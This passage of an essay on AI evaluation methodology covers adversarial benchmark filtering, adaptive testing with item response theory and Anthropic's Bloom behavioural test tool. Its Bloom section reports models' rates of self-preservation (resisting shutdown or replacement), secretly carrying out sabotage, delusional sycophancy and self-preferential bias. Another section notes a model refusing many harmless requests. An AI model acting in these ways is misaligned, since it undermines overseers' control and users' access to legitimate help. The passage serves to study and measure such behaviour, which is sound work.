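Filtering made the tests harder for every model, and stronger adversaries made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense sets, where most models stayed far above chance.

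The ranking of the models depended on which adversary did the filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the common-sense sets, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied with the adversary. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the model under test, the tested model usually fell several places from its rank on the full set, and it never rose.

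Phang and colleagues offer a less damning explanation for the scrambled rankings. A strong filter leaves mostly items that no model can answer, so models guess, and guessing produces random rankings. The scores on the hardest version of MNLI support this explanation. All 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were around 0.6 points apart on average. If the filter had left 1,000 items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and neighbours would often swap places even if the filter wasn't biased against any model.

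Noise doesn't explain the other result so well. The top model can only fall, but a model in the middle should rise about as often as it falls if its rank is changing by luck. Phang and colleagues saw only falls, except among the weakest models, which had nowhere to fall. So there is probably a real penalty for the adversary and its relatives on top of a lot of noise, and either one is enough to make a ranking unreliable.

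They also looked at ANLI and at AdversarialQA, a reading test that people wrote to defeat three models. Both were harder for all models, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the ANLI rounds written against it. They tested only two of the models that people had written questions against, so they treat this result as suggestive. The 18 models they tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most had a different design from today's chatbots. The effect seems likely to have the same direction in today's chatbots, but I would not expect it to be the same size.

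### Disputed labels pile up

Each test item in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five people, and at least three must match for the item to be included. Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less on the items that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Annotators agreed strongly on the items that the filter removed first, whichever adversary was used. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

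Some of this is unavoidable, because a good model's correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 2% of 10,000 items have a wrong answer key, and the adversary always answers those items correctly.

| Adversary's real error rate | Real failures | Wrong answer keys | Share of the set with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 200 | 29% |
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

A stronger adversary leaves a larger share of items with wrong keys, and a perfect model would score only 33% on the second set. If human checkers catch 80% of the wrong keys, the shares fall to 8% and 29%, which may still be too high for comparing two strong models.

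For ambiguous items, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and scoring a model on how well it predicts the whole distribution of human answers, since a single official answer hides the disagreement. Human answers are also useful because an item that both people and models get wrong may just be a bad question. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) argues for using them, and applies item response theory to measure whether a set still captures a gap between people and models. That gap tends to shrink as models improve.

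### What repeated rounds can achieve

Kiela and colleagues hoped for a virtuous cycle in which each round exposes weaknesses and the next model fixes them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far such a cycle can go under generous assumptions:

- There is a fixed distribution of all the items that matter, and a perfect model is possible.
- In each round, developers train a model that errs on at most a share ε of the current data.
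- Writers then find all of that model's errors in the full distribution.
- The next round's data mix the original data with the errors of every earlier model, for example in equal parts.
- The result of the whole process is a majority vote of the models. Its error on the full distribution measures success.

If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough, because no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake. At most one of the three models could be wrong on any item, so their majority vote would always be correct.

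The vote is still much better than one model when ε is small, for example when ε = 1% and the original data match the full distribution.

1. The first model errs on at most 1% of items.
2. Those errors make up half of the second round's data. A model that errs on 1% of that data can fail at most 2% of them, so both models are wrong on at most 0.02% of all items.
3. The second model errs on at most 2% of all items, since the original data make up the other half of its round.
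4. Each earlier model's errors make up a third of the third round's data, so the third model can fail at most 3% of either group. It overlaps with the first model on at most 0.03% of all items and with the second on at most 0.06%.
5. The vote is wrong only where two models are, which is at most 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11% of items.

In general this bound is 11ε², so it shrinks with the square of ε.

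Further rounds may bring no improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases where the error never drops below ε²/8. This is because a model can meet its error target while losing something that earlier models had learned. After 99 rounds, for example, the data have 100 equal parts, so a model with a 1% error rate could fail every item in one of them.

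This is a worst case, and a real benchmark could do better. Simulations tested whether the problem arises in practice, with 100 runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 50 on SNLI. They used only items that a base model had got right, which guaranteed that an error-free solution existed. The vote's error still levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to stay bad even after more rounds.

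Random labels make things worse. If the share of items with random labels exceeds the developers' error rate ε, those items grow to make up a substantial part of the data for some number of rounds. This is the theoretical counterpart of the table of wrong answer keys.

A branching design does better. The organisers run three rounds, combine the three resulting models by vote, and have writers attack the combined model. They add its errors to the starting data for another three rounds, then repeat the process once more. The final model is a vote of the three combined models. Its error shrinks with ε³ rather than ε². Ignoring constants, for ε = 1% that is one in a million rather than one in ten thousand. The design takes nine rounds of training, and the three groups of rounds can't run in parallel, because separate teams of writers might find the same weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues knew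 of no real study with more than 20 rounds, so a third level, which would take 27, looks infeasible.

The theory is about producing better models, but it also implies that comparing them on the latest round alone is not enough. A successful model has low error on everything that matters, and a high score on the latest round doesn't guarantee that. Kiela and colleagues likewise recommend testing on all rounds and on good static sets, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. ANLI shows little forgetting so far, though with only three rounds there was not much to forget. BERT scored 57.3% on round 1 after training on the first two rounds and 57.2% after training on all three, while its MNLI score fell from 86.3% to 85.6%.

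### A worked crossover

Suppose testers have one set written against model A and another written against model B, and they run both models on both sets.

| | Set written against A | Set written against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 62% | 45% | 53.5% |

There are four ways to compare the models, and they disagree badly:

- **On A's set**, B leads by 22 points.
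- **On B's set**, A leads by 15 points.
- **Each model on its own set**, B leads by 45 − 40 = 5 points.
- **Both models on both sets**, B leads by 53.5 − 50 = 3.5 points.

The last comparison is the *crossed design*. Each model takes one set written against it and one written against its rival, so the disadvantage cancels out if it is equally large for both. The size of that disadvantage, the own-set penalty, is the average score on the rival's set minus the average score on the model's own set:

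(60 + 62)/2 − (40 + 45)/2 = 61 − 42.5 = 18.5 points

B's 22-point lead on A's set is its real lead of 3.5 points plus A's penalty of 18.5. A's 15-point lead on B's set is B's penalty of 18.5 points minus B's real lead of 3.5. Comparing the models on their own sets removes the penalty but not the difference in difficulty between the sets. The models average 51% on A's set and 52.5% on B's, so B's set is 1.5 points easier, which raises B's lead in that comparison from 3.5 points to 5.

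This calculation uses percentage points, which is reasonable here because all the scores are near 50%. If some were near 0% or 100%, the tester should convert all the scores to logits first. In logits, B's lead is 0.14 and the penalty is 0.75.

With 500 items in each set and unrelated results on each item, the 3.5-point lead and the 18.5-point penalty each have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The lead could easily be due to chance, but the penalty is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

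A more fundamental problem is that the lead depends on the assumption that the penalty is the same for both models, which the four scores cannot test. They are just enough to calculate four quantities (the overall average, the lead, the difference between the sets and the penalty). Suppose the writers who attacked A were better at finding its particular weaknesses, so that A's penalty is 22 points and B's is 15. The same four scores would then fit two models of equal ability.

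The tester can tell these accounts apart with a third set, written against an unrelated model C. Neither A nor B has a penalty on it, so a lead of about 3.5 points for B would support the first account, and a tie would support the second. If C also takes all three sets, the tester has nine scores for six unknown quantities, which leaves three to test the assumptions with. The tester can estimate all six quantities at once, using the method that ForecastBench uses for forecasters and questions and adding one term for a model on the set written against it.

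### Recent tests with AI-written sets

More recent studies have examined a related question, whether an AI model does better or worse on test items written by models in its own family. In these studies, several models write tests and several models take each one.

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six to eight models write tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Ten to twelve models answered them, producing about 152,000 graded answers to valid items. To measure the family effect, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on tests written by other families from its average on tests written by its own. The gap varied. Claude and Qwen3, for example, did worse on items from their own families.

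*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) checks whether model families have an advantage on items they generated, rather than a disadvantage on items written to defeat them. It uses a test in which models look for the anomaly in a text, and compares each family's accuracy on its own items with other families' accuracy on the same items. The difference was close to zero for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and no family scored highest on its own items.

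Each measure leaves out something that the crossed design includes. The worked example shows what goes wrong:

| Measure | Result for A | Result for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, own set minus other set (as in *BenchBench*) | −20 | −17 | −18.5 |
| Same set, own model minus other model (as in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*) | −22 | −15 | −18.5 |

The first row makes a model that writes hard tests appear to have a penalty even if its tests are hard for everyone, and the second does the same for a family that is weak everywhere. Both errors cancel in the average over all families, but not in the figure for a single family. The results for Claude and Qwen3 may therefore reflect the difficulty of their tests as much as any family effect. The near-zero results for all four families are more convincing, since a real effect would have to offset each family's general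 strength almost exactly.

Neither study contradicts Phang and colleagues, because writing a test is different from being its target. The models in *BenchBench* wrote test items from a summary of the subject, and although some items were meant to be tricky, nobody kept an item because a particular model had failed it. Writing the test can give a model an advantage, as Xu and colleagues found in translation. The 2021 filtering experiment is still the most direct evidence on how the target model performs, and it is worth repeating with current models.

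*BenchBench* reports that models whose tests had more invalid items also tended to write valid items that separated strong from weak models less well (the correlation was −0.62, though across only a handful of test writers). Zheng and colleagues suspect that many tests look hard because their items are faulty or ambiguous.

### Running the comparison

A tester who needs adversarial items and a fair comparison can proceed as follows.

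1. **Use several adversaries from different developers.** Collect the same number of items against each, with the same writers, instructions and limit on tries. Keep a record of all attempts, including the ones that failed to fool the model.
2. **Recheck the labels.** Have people answer each item without seeing the writer's answer or the model's. Give extra attention to items that nearly every model fails, and report disputed ones separately.
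3. **Run every model on every set,** including a fresh run of each adversary on its own set.
4. **Report own-set results separately.** Base the main comparison on sets written against other models, and count close relatives of an adversary as if they were the adversary.
5. **Add a set that nobody wrote against a model.** It shows how the models do on ordinary items, which adversarial sets can't.

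The third step takes less work if the tester stores the models. According to Thrush and colleagues, Dynabench automatically ran every model that users had uploaded whenever a new dataset was added to a task.

Pooling the items from all the adversaries into one set reduces the penalty but doesn't replace the fourth step, because it still favors new models. With five adversaries and a penalty of 18.5 points on a model's own items, each adversary loses 18.5/5 = 3.7 points on the pooled set. A new model that was not among the five loses nothing, so it starts 3.7 points ahead of each of them. On a leaderboard where the previous leaders serve as adversaries, every new model would get this advantage, and the chart would show progress even if the models had stopped improving.

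## Giving each model its own items on one scale

A tester can give each model different items and still compare the results fairly. This requires knowing how hard each item is and choosing each model's items by difficulty rather than by whether that model fails them, because a set written to defeat one model is unfair to it.

Suppose model X takes items of difficulty 2 and passes 60% of them, while model Y takes items of difficulty 0 and passes 70%. X's ability is 2 + ln(0.60/0.40) = 2.41, and Y's is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Y has the higher pass rate, but X is better by 1.56 logits and would pass about 92% of Y's items. This conclusion depends on the difficulties being accurate. If the true difficulty of X's items were 0.44, the two models would be equally able.

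### Which items are worth giving

An item that a model is almost certain to pass adds little to what the tester already knows, and so does one it is almost certain to fail. Under the Rasch model, the information from one attempt at an item is

information = p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of success. The formula compares a signal with its noise. If ability rises slightly, the chance of success rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per logit, and the result of one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance, which leaves p(1 − p). It is largest when p is 50%, where the item's difficulty equals the model's ability.

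The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a standard error of 0.2 logits, the total has to be 25.

| Chance of success on each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 119 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

The model's success rate on the items doesn't have to be exactly 50%, since even at 70% it takes only about a fifth more items to get the same precision. On a nearly saturated set, it takes many more.

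### Adaptive testing from an existing bank

Exam developers use this principle in computerized adaptive testing, which draws on a bank of items with known difficulties:

1. Start with a rough guess at ability, usually the middle of the scale.
2. Give the most informative item that the test taker hasn't seen.
3. Update the ability estimate after the answer.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches a maximum length.

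Suppose the tester starts by assuming that abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates a model's ability as its most likely value. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, and the estimate rises to 0.40. It passes an item of difficulty 0.40, and the estimate rises to 0.74. It then fails an item of difficulty 0.74, and the estimate falls to 0.45. The changes in the estimate get smaller as answers accumulate.

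Choosing the next item based on the model's earlier answers doesn't bias the result the way adversarial selection does, because the answer to the new item counts whether it is right or wrong.

Under the Rasch model, matching items to a model's ability reduces the number of items needed moderately for an average model and greatly for an extreme one. If a fixed set has difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, a model of ability 0 needs about 166 of its items for a standard error of 0.2, and a model of ability 4 needs about 560. With perfectly matched items, either needs only 100. Larger reductions require a statistical model that lets discrimination vary between items. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the probability of a correct answer, so one item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four with a discrimination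 of 1 at the same p.

### Savings and errors in two systems

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to six benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark using results from 102 language models, then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 points during training. Their system, Fluid Benchmarking, gives a fixed number of items.

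One measure was how far a model's predicted rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The other was how much its results varied from one point in training to the next. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
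| Rank distance | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Rank distance | Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variation | Random items, percentage correct | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Variation | Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Variation | Adaptive items, ability | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers. With 50 items or more, most of the reduction in variation came from choosing items adaptively. Fifty adaptive items also did better than scoring by percentage correct on the full benchmarks, which had a rank distance of 9.1 and a variation of 23.8. I would not rely on the 23.8, because it makes a full benchmark look noisier than a random sample of 500 items. The variation measure divides by a model's total change over training, which can be close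 to zero.

Adaptive selection also avoided most mislabelled items, because they tend to discriminate poorly between models. On MMLU, a random test of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01.

ATLAS, the system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, uses much larger calibration groups and stops testing when the standard error falls to a chosen limit. Its three-parameter model allows for guessing. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't give every model the same few. Any two models shared between 11% and 23% of their items, which limits the damage if some items leak.

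The table gives its results with the strictest limit, a standard error of 0.1. The ability error is the average distance from the estimate based on the whole bank, and the score error is the average distance from the percentage correct on the whole bank. The last column gives the score error for 100 random items.

| Benchmark | Bank | Calibration models | Items used | Ability error | Score error | Score error, 100 random items |
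|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 4,680 | 70 | 0.155 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 4,635 | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 3,467 | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 3,775 | 70 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| ARC | 839 | 3,747 | 89 | 0.084 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

ATLAS used between about 1% and 11% of each bank. But a standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, and on three benchmarks the actual error was nearly twice that. Some tests may have reached the 500-item maximum before they were precise enough, or the items may not follow the fitted curves closely. For predicting a percentage, 100 random items, which is more than ATLAS used, did as well or better on three of the five benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore easier to justify when the tester wants a position on a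 scale than when a percentage is enough.

The calibration also worked less well for newer models. When ARC items were calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024, the ability error for 322 later models was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. Holding out a whole family of 321 models raised the error only from 0.084 to 0.091. Both comparisons treat the whole-bank estimate as the truth, so they can't detect an error in the item difficulties that affects both the short and the long test.

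### Where a bank runs out

Adaptive testing needs enough items at every difficulty level. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) notes that exam developers usually estimate difficulty by trying new items on real test takers, which is slow and expensive. Asking an AI generator for a hard item doesn't replace these trials. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which describes the automatic generation of 9,074 school test items, warns that its "easy" and "hard" labels show the difficulty requested from the generator, not how students would do.

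The top of the scale is the hardest part to fill. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than the whole calibration group will quickly reach those items, and their difficulty values can't distinguish hard items from extremely hard ones.

A tester can fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty by adding items. Sun and colleagues did this by having an AI system rewrite existing items. Adding three items per benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by 21% to 39% in total. This improves a set that all models share, but it doesn't search for any one model's level.

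### Writing new items for one model

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* introduced in May 2026, does search for that level. It covers four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with several constraints, and keeping to a correct answer when a user pushes back. Each behaviour has its own scale, on which "ability" means the tendency to do the desired thing.

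The first stage builds the bank:

1. A program combines basic requests with up to three features that make them harder, such as a length limit on an essay. This gives 500 items for each behaviour.
2. Nine reference models attempt every item up to 40 times. A full run takes 180,000 answers per behaviour, and dropping uninformative items after 14 attempts saves about 15% on average.
3. The tester keeps items that at least one reference model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. Between 183 and 416 items remain per behaviour.
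4. A Rasch model estimates the difficulties of these anchor items, which then stay frozen.

Repeated attempts help the tester see where the Rasch model is wrong. Suppose it predicts a 50% chance of success and the real chance is 80%. One success is compatible with both, but 32 successes in 40 attempts would be almost four standard errors above the predicted 20.

A new model first takes an adaptive test on the anchors, again with 40 attempts per item. If its estimate stays more than 0.5 logits outside the reference panel's range, the system writes new items for it. The search scores each candidate with

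reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the new model's observed success rate. An item at 50% earns 1 and an item at 90% earns 0.2. The program then favours requests and features that have earned high rewards, adds features when items are too easy, and removes them when items are too hard. It aims for 50 items.

The new items' difficulties are not yet known on the shared scale. A success rate of 50% means that an item's difficulty equals the model's ability, but both could be 2 or both could be 5. So the nine reference models attempt the new items too, which takes up to 18,000 more answers. The tester holds the reference models' abilities fixed, uses their answers to estimate each item's difficulty, and can then re-estimate the new model's ability. This is a form of fixed-parameter calibration, so earlier results do not change.

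### Removing a reference model, and adding new ones

To test the scale's stability, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* removed each reference model in turn and recalibrated the anchors. The order of difficulty barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978. The typical item's difficulty moved by about 0.1 logits, and the removed model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08.

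However, some individual items moved by more than 10 logits, and the typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce if the Rasch model were correct. Averaging over hundreds of items hides these faults. The Rasch model still predicted held-out results best for three of the four behaviours, so more complex models are not an easy remedy with a panel this small. A three-parameter model did better on the fourth behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

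Five models from families outside the panel were a harder test: Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, granite-4.1-8b, phi-4, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Falcon-H1R-7B. In 13 of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour, the estimate from all the anchors fell within the panel's range. In those 13, the short adaptive test differed from the all-anchor estimate by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the behaviour. A test of 20 well-matched items with 40 attempts each would have a nominal standard error of only 0.07 logits, so the choice of items matters more than that figure suggests.

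In the other seven cases, the model fell outside the range. The average difference in these cases was between 0.4 and 0.7 logits for three of the behaviours. Constrained instructions had one such case, close to the edge of the range, with a difference of 0.09 logits.

### Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests

The most extreme case was Falcon-H1R-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on refusing harmful requests. The panel's abilities ran from −0.76 to +1.05, and every estimate put Falcon far above that range. The table also shows Falcon's lead over phi-4, another model above the range, and Falcon's predicted chance of refusing a request whose difficulty matches the strongest reference model's ability.

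| Items used | Falcon's ability | Chance of refusing at difficulty 1.05 | Lead over phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection of anchors | 4.91 | 98% | 2.15 |
| All 293 anchors | 3.60 | 93% | 1.41 |
| All anchors and the new items | 3.28 | 90% | 1.02 |
| Adaptive selection and the new items | 3.12 | 89% | 0.32 |

The first estimate is high because the anchors were too easy. An anchor stays in the bank only if some reference model passes it at least 20% of the time, so under the Rasch model the hardest anchors should have a difficulty near 1.05 + 1.39 = 2.44. If Falcon's ability is about 3.3, it would pass even the hardest anchors 70% of the time. When a model's ability is that far above the anchors, a few extra successes can raise its estimate a lot.

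The search found 50 items, of which 47 were usable. Adding them cut the difference between the short and the full test from 1.31 logits to 0.16. This drop doesn't by itself show that the estimates improved, because the two later estimates share the new items, which pulls them together even if the items' difficulties are wrong. For phi-4 on the same behaviour, the difference hardly changed, from 0.57 to 0.54.

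Falcon's last two estimates differ by 0.16 logits, which is more than their reported standard errors of 0.03 and 0.05. Those errors treat the item difficulties as exact. The evidence is good enough to say that Falcon refuses harmful requests much more readily than any model in the panel. Falcon also scores higher than phi-4, but the estimated lead ranges from 0.3 to 1.0 logits even after the new items.

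A high position on this scale also doesn't show that a model is safe in general. Falcon's estimate for answering harmless requests that look harmful was −2.20, well below the panel's minimum of −1.27. It seems to refuse many requests whether or not they are harmful.

### How far nine older models can stretch the scale

The nine reference models are open models released in 2024 or 2025, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and six are from the Qwen and Gemma families. The nine span less than 2 logits on harmful requests. Placing a much stronger model on the scale means measuring items that nearly all the reference models fail.

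Suppose for simplicity that all nine have an ability of 0. Together they make 360 attempts at each new item. The last column of the table shows what happens if the judge, the AI model that grades the answers, wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes.

| True difficulty | Expected successes in 360 attempts | Estimated difficulty with 2% false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 1.8 |
| 3.28 (Falcon's level) | 13 | 2.8 |
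| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

At Falcon's level, chance alone gives a single item's difficulty a standard error of about 0.28 logits. Averaging over 47 items reduces that to 0.04, which is negligible. A grading error doesn't average out, and an error rate of 2% would place Falcon's items, and therefore Falcon, almost half a logit too low. No item could appear harder than about 3.9 logits, so two very strong models that differ by a full logit could get nearly the same score. Weak models that occasionally succeed by luck would have the same effect.

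According to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, a systematic judging error should shift a whole category by a constant, which would leave comparisons intact. The table suggests this holds only near the middle of the scale. A program checks the answers for constrained instructions, so the concern applies mainly to the other three behaviours, where an AI model also composes the items. Replacing that model would change which items the search finds, but the panel would still measure the new items directly.

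Very easy items can distort the scale in the same way. For a model far below the panel, the search finds items that every reference model nearly always passes, and a few wrongly recorded failures on these items distort the scale.

The search also brings back a milder form of the adversarial problem, because it selects items using the new model's own results. Some items that the model passes about 50% of the time will match its general ability, but others will be easier items that happen to hit one of its weaknesses. Models in the panel usually pass those easier items, so including them makes the new model look less able than it is. This happened with a small DeepSeek model in the panel. On harmful requests, the search looked for items it would pass 50% of the time, but its overall ability implied a pass rate of 83% on the items selected. Using those items alone would place the model roughly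 1.6 logits too low. The six held-out cases with completed searches show no consistent shift in either direction, so the size of this effect for a new model is unclear.

### What would show that the scale reaches frontier models

None of the five held-out models has more than 14 billion parameters, and none is close to the most capable models of the day. There are several ways to find out whether the scale extends to models that capable.

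The most direct check is to calibrate the same new items with a second panel of much stronger models. The original anchors and a series of intermediate models link this panel to the scale. If Falcon's items average 3.2 with the old panel and within a few tenths of that with the new one, the extrapolation worked. If they average 4.5 with the new panel, the old one had compressed the top of the scale. The intermediate models should be no more than about 2 logits apart, so that each still passes around 5 of 40 attempts at items whose difficulty matches the next model's ability.

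Frontier models can also take each other's items. Suppose the scale puts model P at 4 and model Q at 5. Q should pass about 73% of the items on which P scores 50%, and P should pass about 27% of the items on which Q scores 50%. If each model does better on the other's items than these figures predict, the search has been finding weaknesses specific to each model.

Finally, the tester can predict a frontier model's success rate on new items that the search did not choose for it. These items should have difficulties near the model's estimated ability, because on much easier items a prediction of 99% would be right for almost any strong model. People should check the grading, especially of the weaker models' rare successes, since those few answers determine the estimated difficulty of the hardest items.

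## Comparing results from AI-generated behaviour and safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* showed that refusal questions with fixed wording can be placed on one scale. Scores are harder to compare when an AI model invents a situation, plays the people in it and grades the outcome. The tester has no fixed item to calibrate, and the test changes with every reply from the model being tested (the target).

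### How Bloom produces a score

Bloom, Anthropic's open-source tool for this kind of test, measures how often a model shows a behaviour that a researcher describes in words. Gupta and colleagues divide the work into four stages, and an AI model carries out each one:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads the description and any example transcripts, then writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might show up.
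2. *Ideation.* A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Each scenario sets the situation, the user's character, any tools, and the target's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions.
3. *Rollout.* A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or at the turn limit.
4. *Judgment.* A judge model reads the transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10.

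The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

Bloom's configuration file is called the *seed*. Reusing a Bloom seed repeats the instructions for generating items but can produce different items, whereas a template program produces the same items every time it runs with the same seed.

| The seed fixes | Still varies between runs |
|---|---|
| The behaviour description and example transcripts | The scenarios that a model writes from them |
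| The model and reasoning effort for each stage | What those models write on a given day |
| The maximum number of turns | The actual length and course of each conversation |
| Whether there are tools or a simulated user | What the tools return and the user says |
| The judge and the qualities it scores | The score, even for the same transcript |

Gupta and colleagues advise testers to always cite a Bloom score with its seed. The software version matters too, because the software supplies the prompts for each stage.

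A tester can remove some of this variation. Single-turn tests can use the same messages for every target. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for a newer implementation, describes scenarios as files that a tester can keep and reuse. Reusing them gives every target the same starting scenarios, though the conversations still diverge.

Scenarios can also be too similar to count as separate evidence. With a low diversity setting, a set of 50 can consist of five versions each of ten basic scenarios. If results within each group of five have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 50 conversations provide only about as much information as 17 unrelated ones.

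### The published comparison of 16 models

In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues released results for four behaviours:

- *Delusional sycophancy* means going along with a user's delusions, in conversations of up to five turns.
- *Instructed long-horizon sabotage* means secretly completing a harmful side task that the target's instructions ask for, over 15 turns.
- *Self-preservation* means resisting shutdown or replacement, over five turns.
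- *Self-preferential bias* means choosing its own work when it should judge neutrally, in a single turn.

For each model and behaviour, Bloom generated three sets of 100 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran the conversations and judged them. Each target got its own scenarios, so the comparison rests on random draws from one generator. Anthropic's announcement gives these elicitation rates, where lower is better:

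| | Sycophancy | Sabotage | Self-preservation | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 43% |
| Most GPT models | 9–52% | 12–49% | 15–67% | 53–61% |

DeepSeek V3 was at or near the top on most behaviours, with rates of 70% to 91%, and its large gaps over the lower-scoring models are far beyond chance. The GPT models' 8-point range on self-preference could be due to chance. With 300 unrelated conversations per model, two rates near 57% must differ by about 8 points to be significant at the 95% level, and a gap of that size is more likely to arise by chance when comparing the highest and lowest of several models.

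The three repeat sets mostly gave similar rates, which shows that fresh scenarios from Opus 4.1 made little difference. But all three sets used the same writer, simulated user and judge, so repeat runs can't reveal an error that affects all three sets.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues rated 40 transcripts by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of 11 judges. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The comparison also favoured Opus 4.1, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

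A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than people did, the correlation could still be perfect, but transcripts that people scored 5 or 6 would count towards the elicitation rate. Agreement on which transcripts reach the threshold therefore matters more. Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores.

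Another check compared ordinary models with versions instructed to behave oddly, for instance by flattering the user. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of ten odd behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This suggests that Bloom can detect large differences in behaviour, but doesn't establish that it can detect one as small as 40% versus 45%.

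### Changes that move the score while the target stays the same

A bias score can depend on which model writes the test questions. Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than the other models did. A model that takes sides only when a question is slanted would look less biased on GPT-5's questions than on Grok 4's.

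**Simulated user.** Four models also took turns playing the user in the same scenarios. One target was instructed to become more and more cheerful. Its average score was about 1 point above the ordinary model's when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points for the other three. A tester who had used only GPT-5 as the user might have concluded that the behaviour was nearly absent.

Adding more turns can raise or lower the measured rate of a behaviour. Sabotage needs a long task, but self-preference tended to fall after the first turn because the target model had a chance to reverse its choice.

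The correlation between judge scores and human ratings fell to 0.47 with GPT-5 as the judge and 0.23 with GPT-OSS-120B. When judges scored the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's often did.

The choice of threshold can change which model has the higher rate. Suppose two models are each scored on 100 conversations. Model A gets 20 scores of 7 or more and five scores of 6, while model B gets 15 scores of 7 or more and 20 scores of 6. A has the higher rate at a threshold of 7 (20% against 15%), but B has the higher rate at a threshold of 6 (35% against 25%).

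The same score can mean different things in different software versions. Gupta and colleagues group scores of 7 to 10 as high. In Petri Bloom, the model that writes the scenarios also writes the scoring guide, with separate bands for 5–7 and 8–10. A score of 7 is therefore in the top band in one version and the second-highest band in the other. Regenerating the scenarios can also change the scoring guide, which changes what the threshold means.

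Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that such choices change the absolute rates but says that rankings stay largely consistent. The evidence for consistent rankings is mixed. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models on self-preference under different settings and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting gives the same order. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the turn limit and 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. With four effort levels, a W of 0.38 implies an average rank correlation of only 0.17 between pairs of levels. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference rate in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three models depended heavily on the evaluator's effort.

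### Swapping one part at a time
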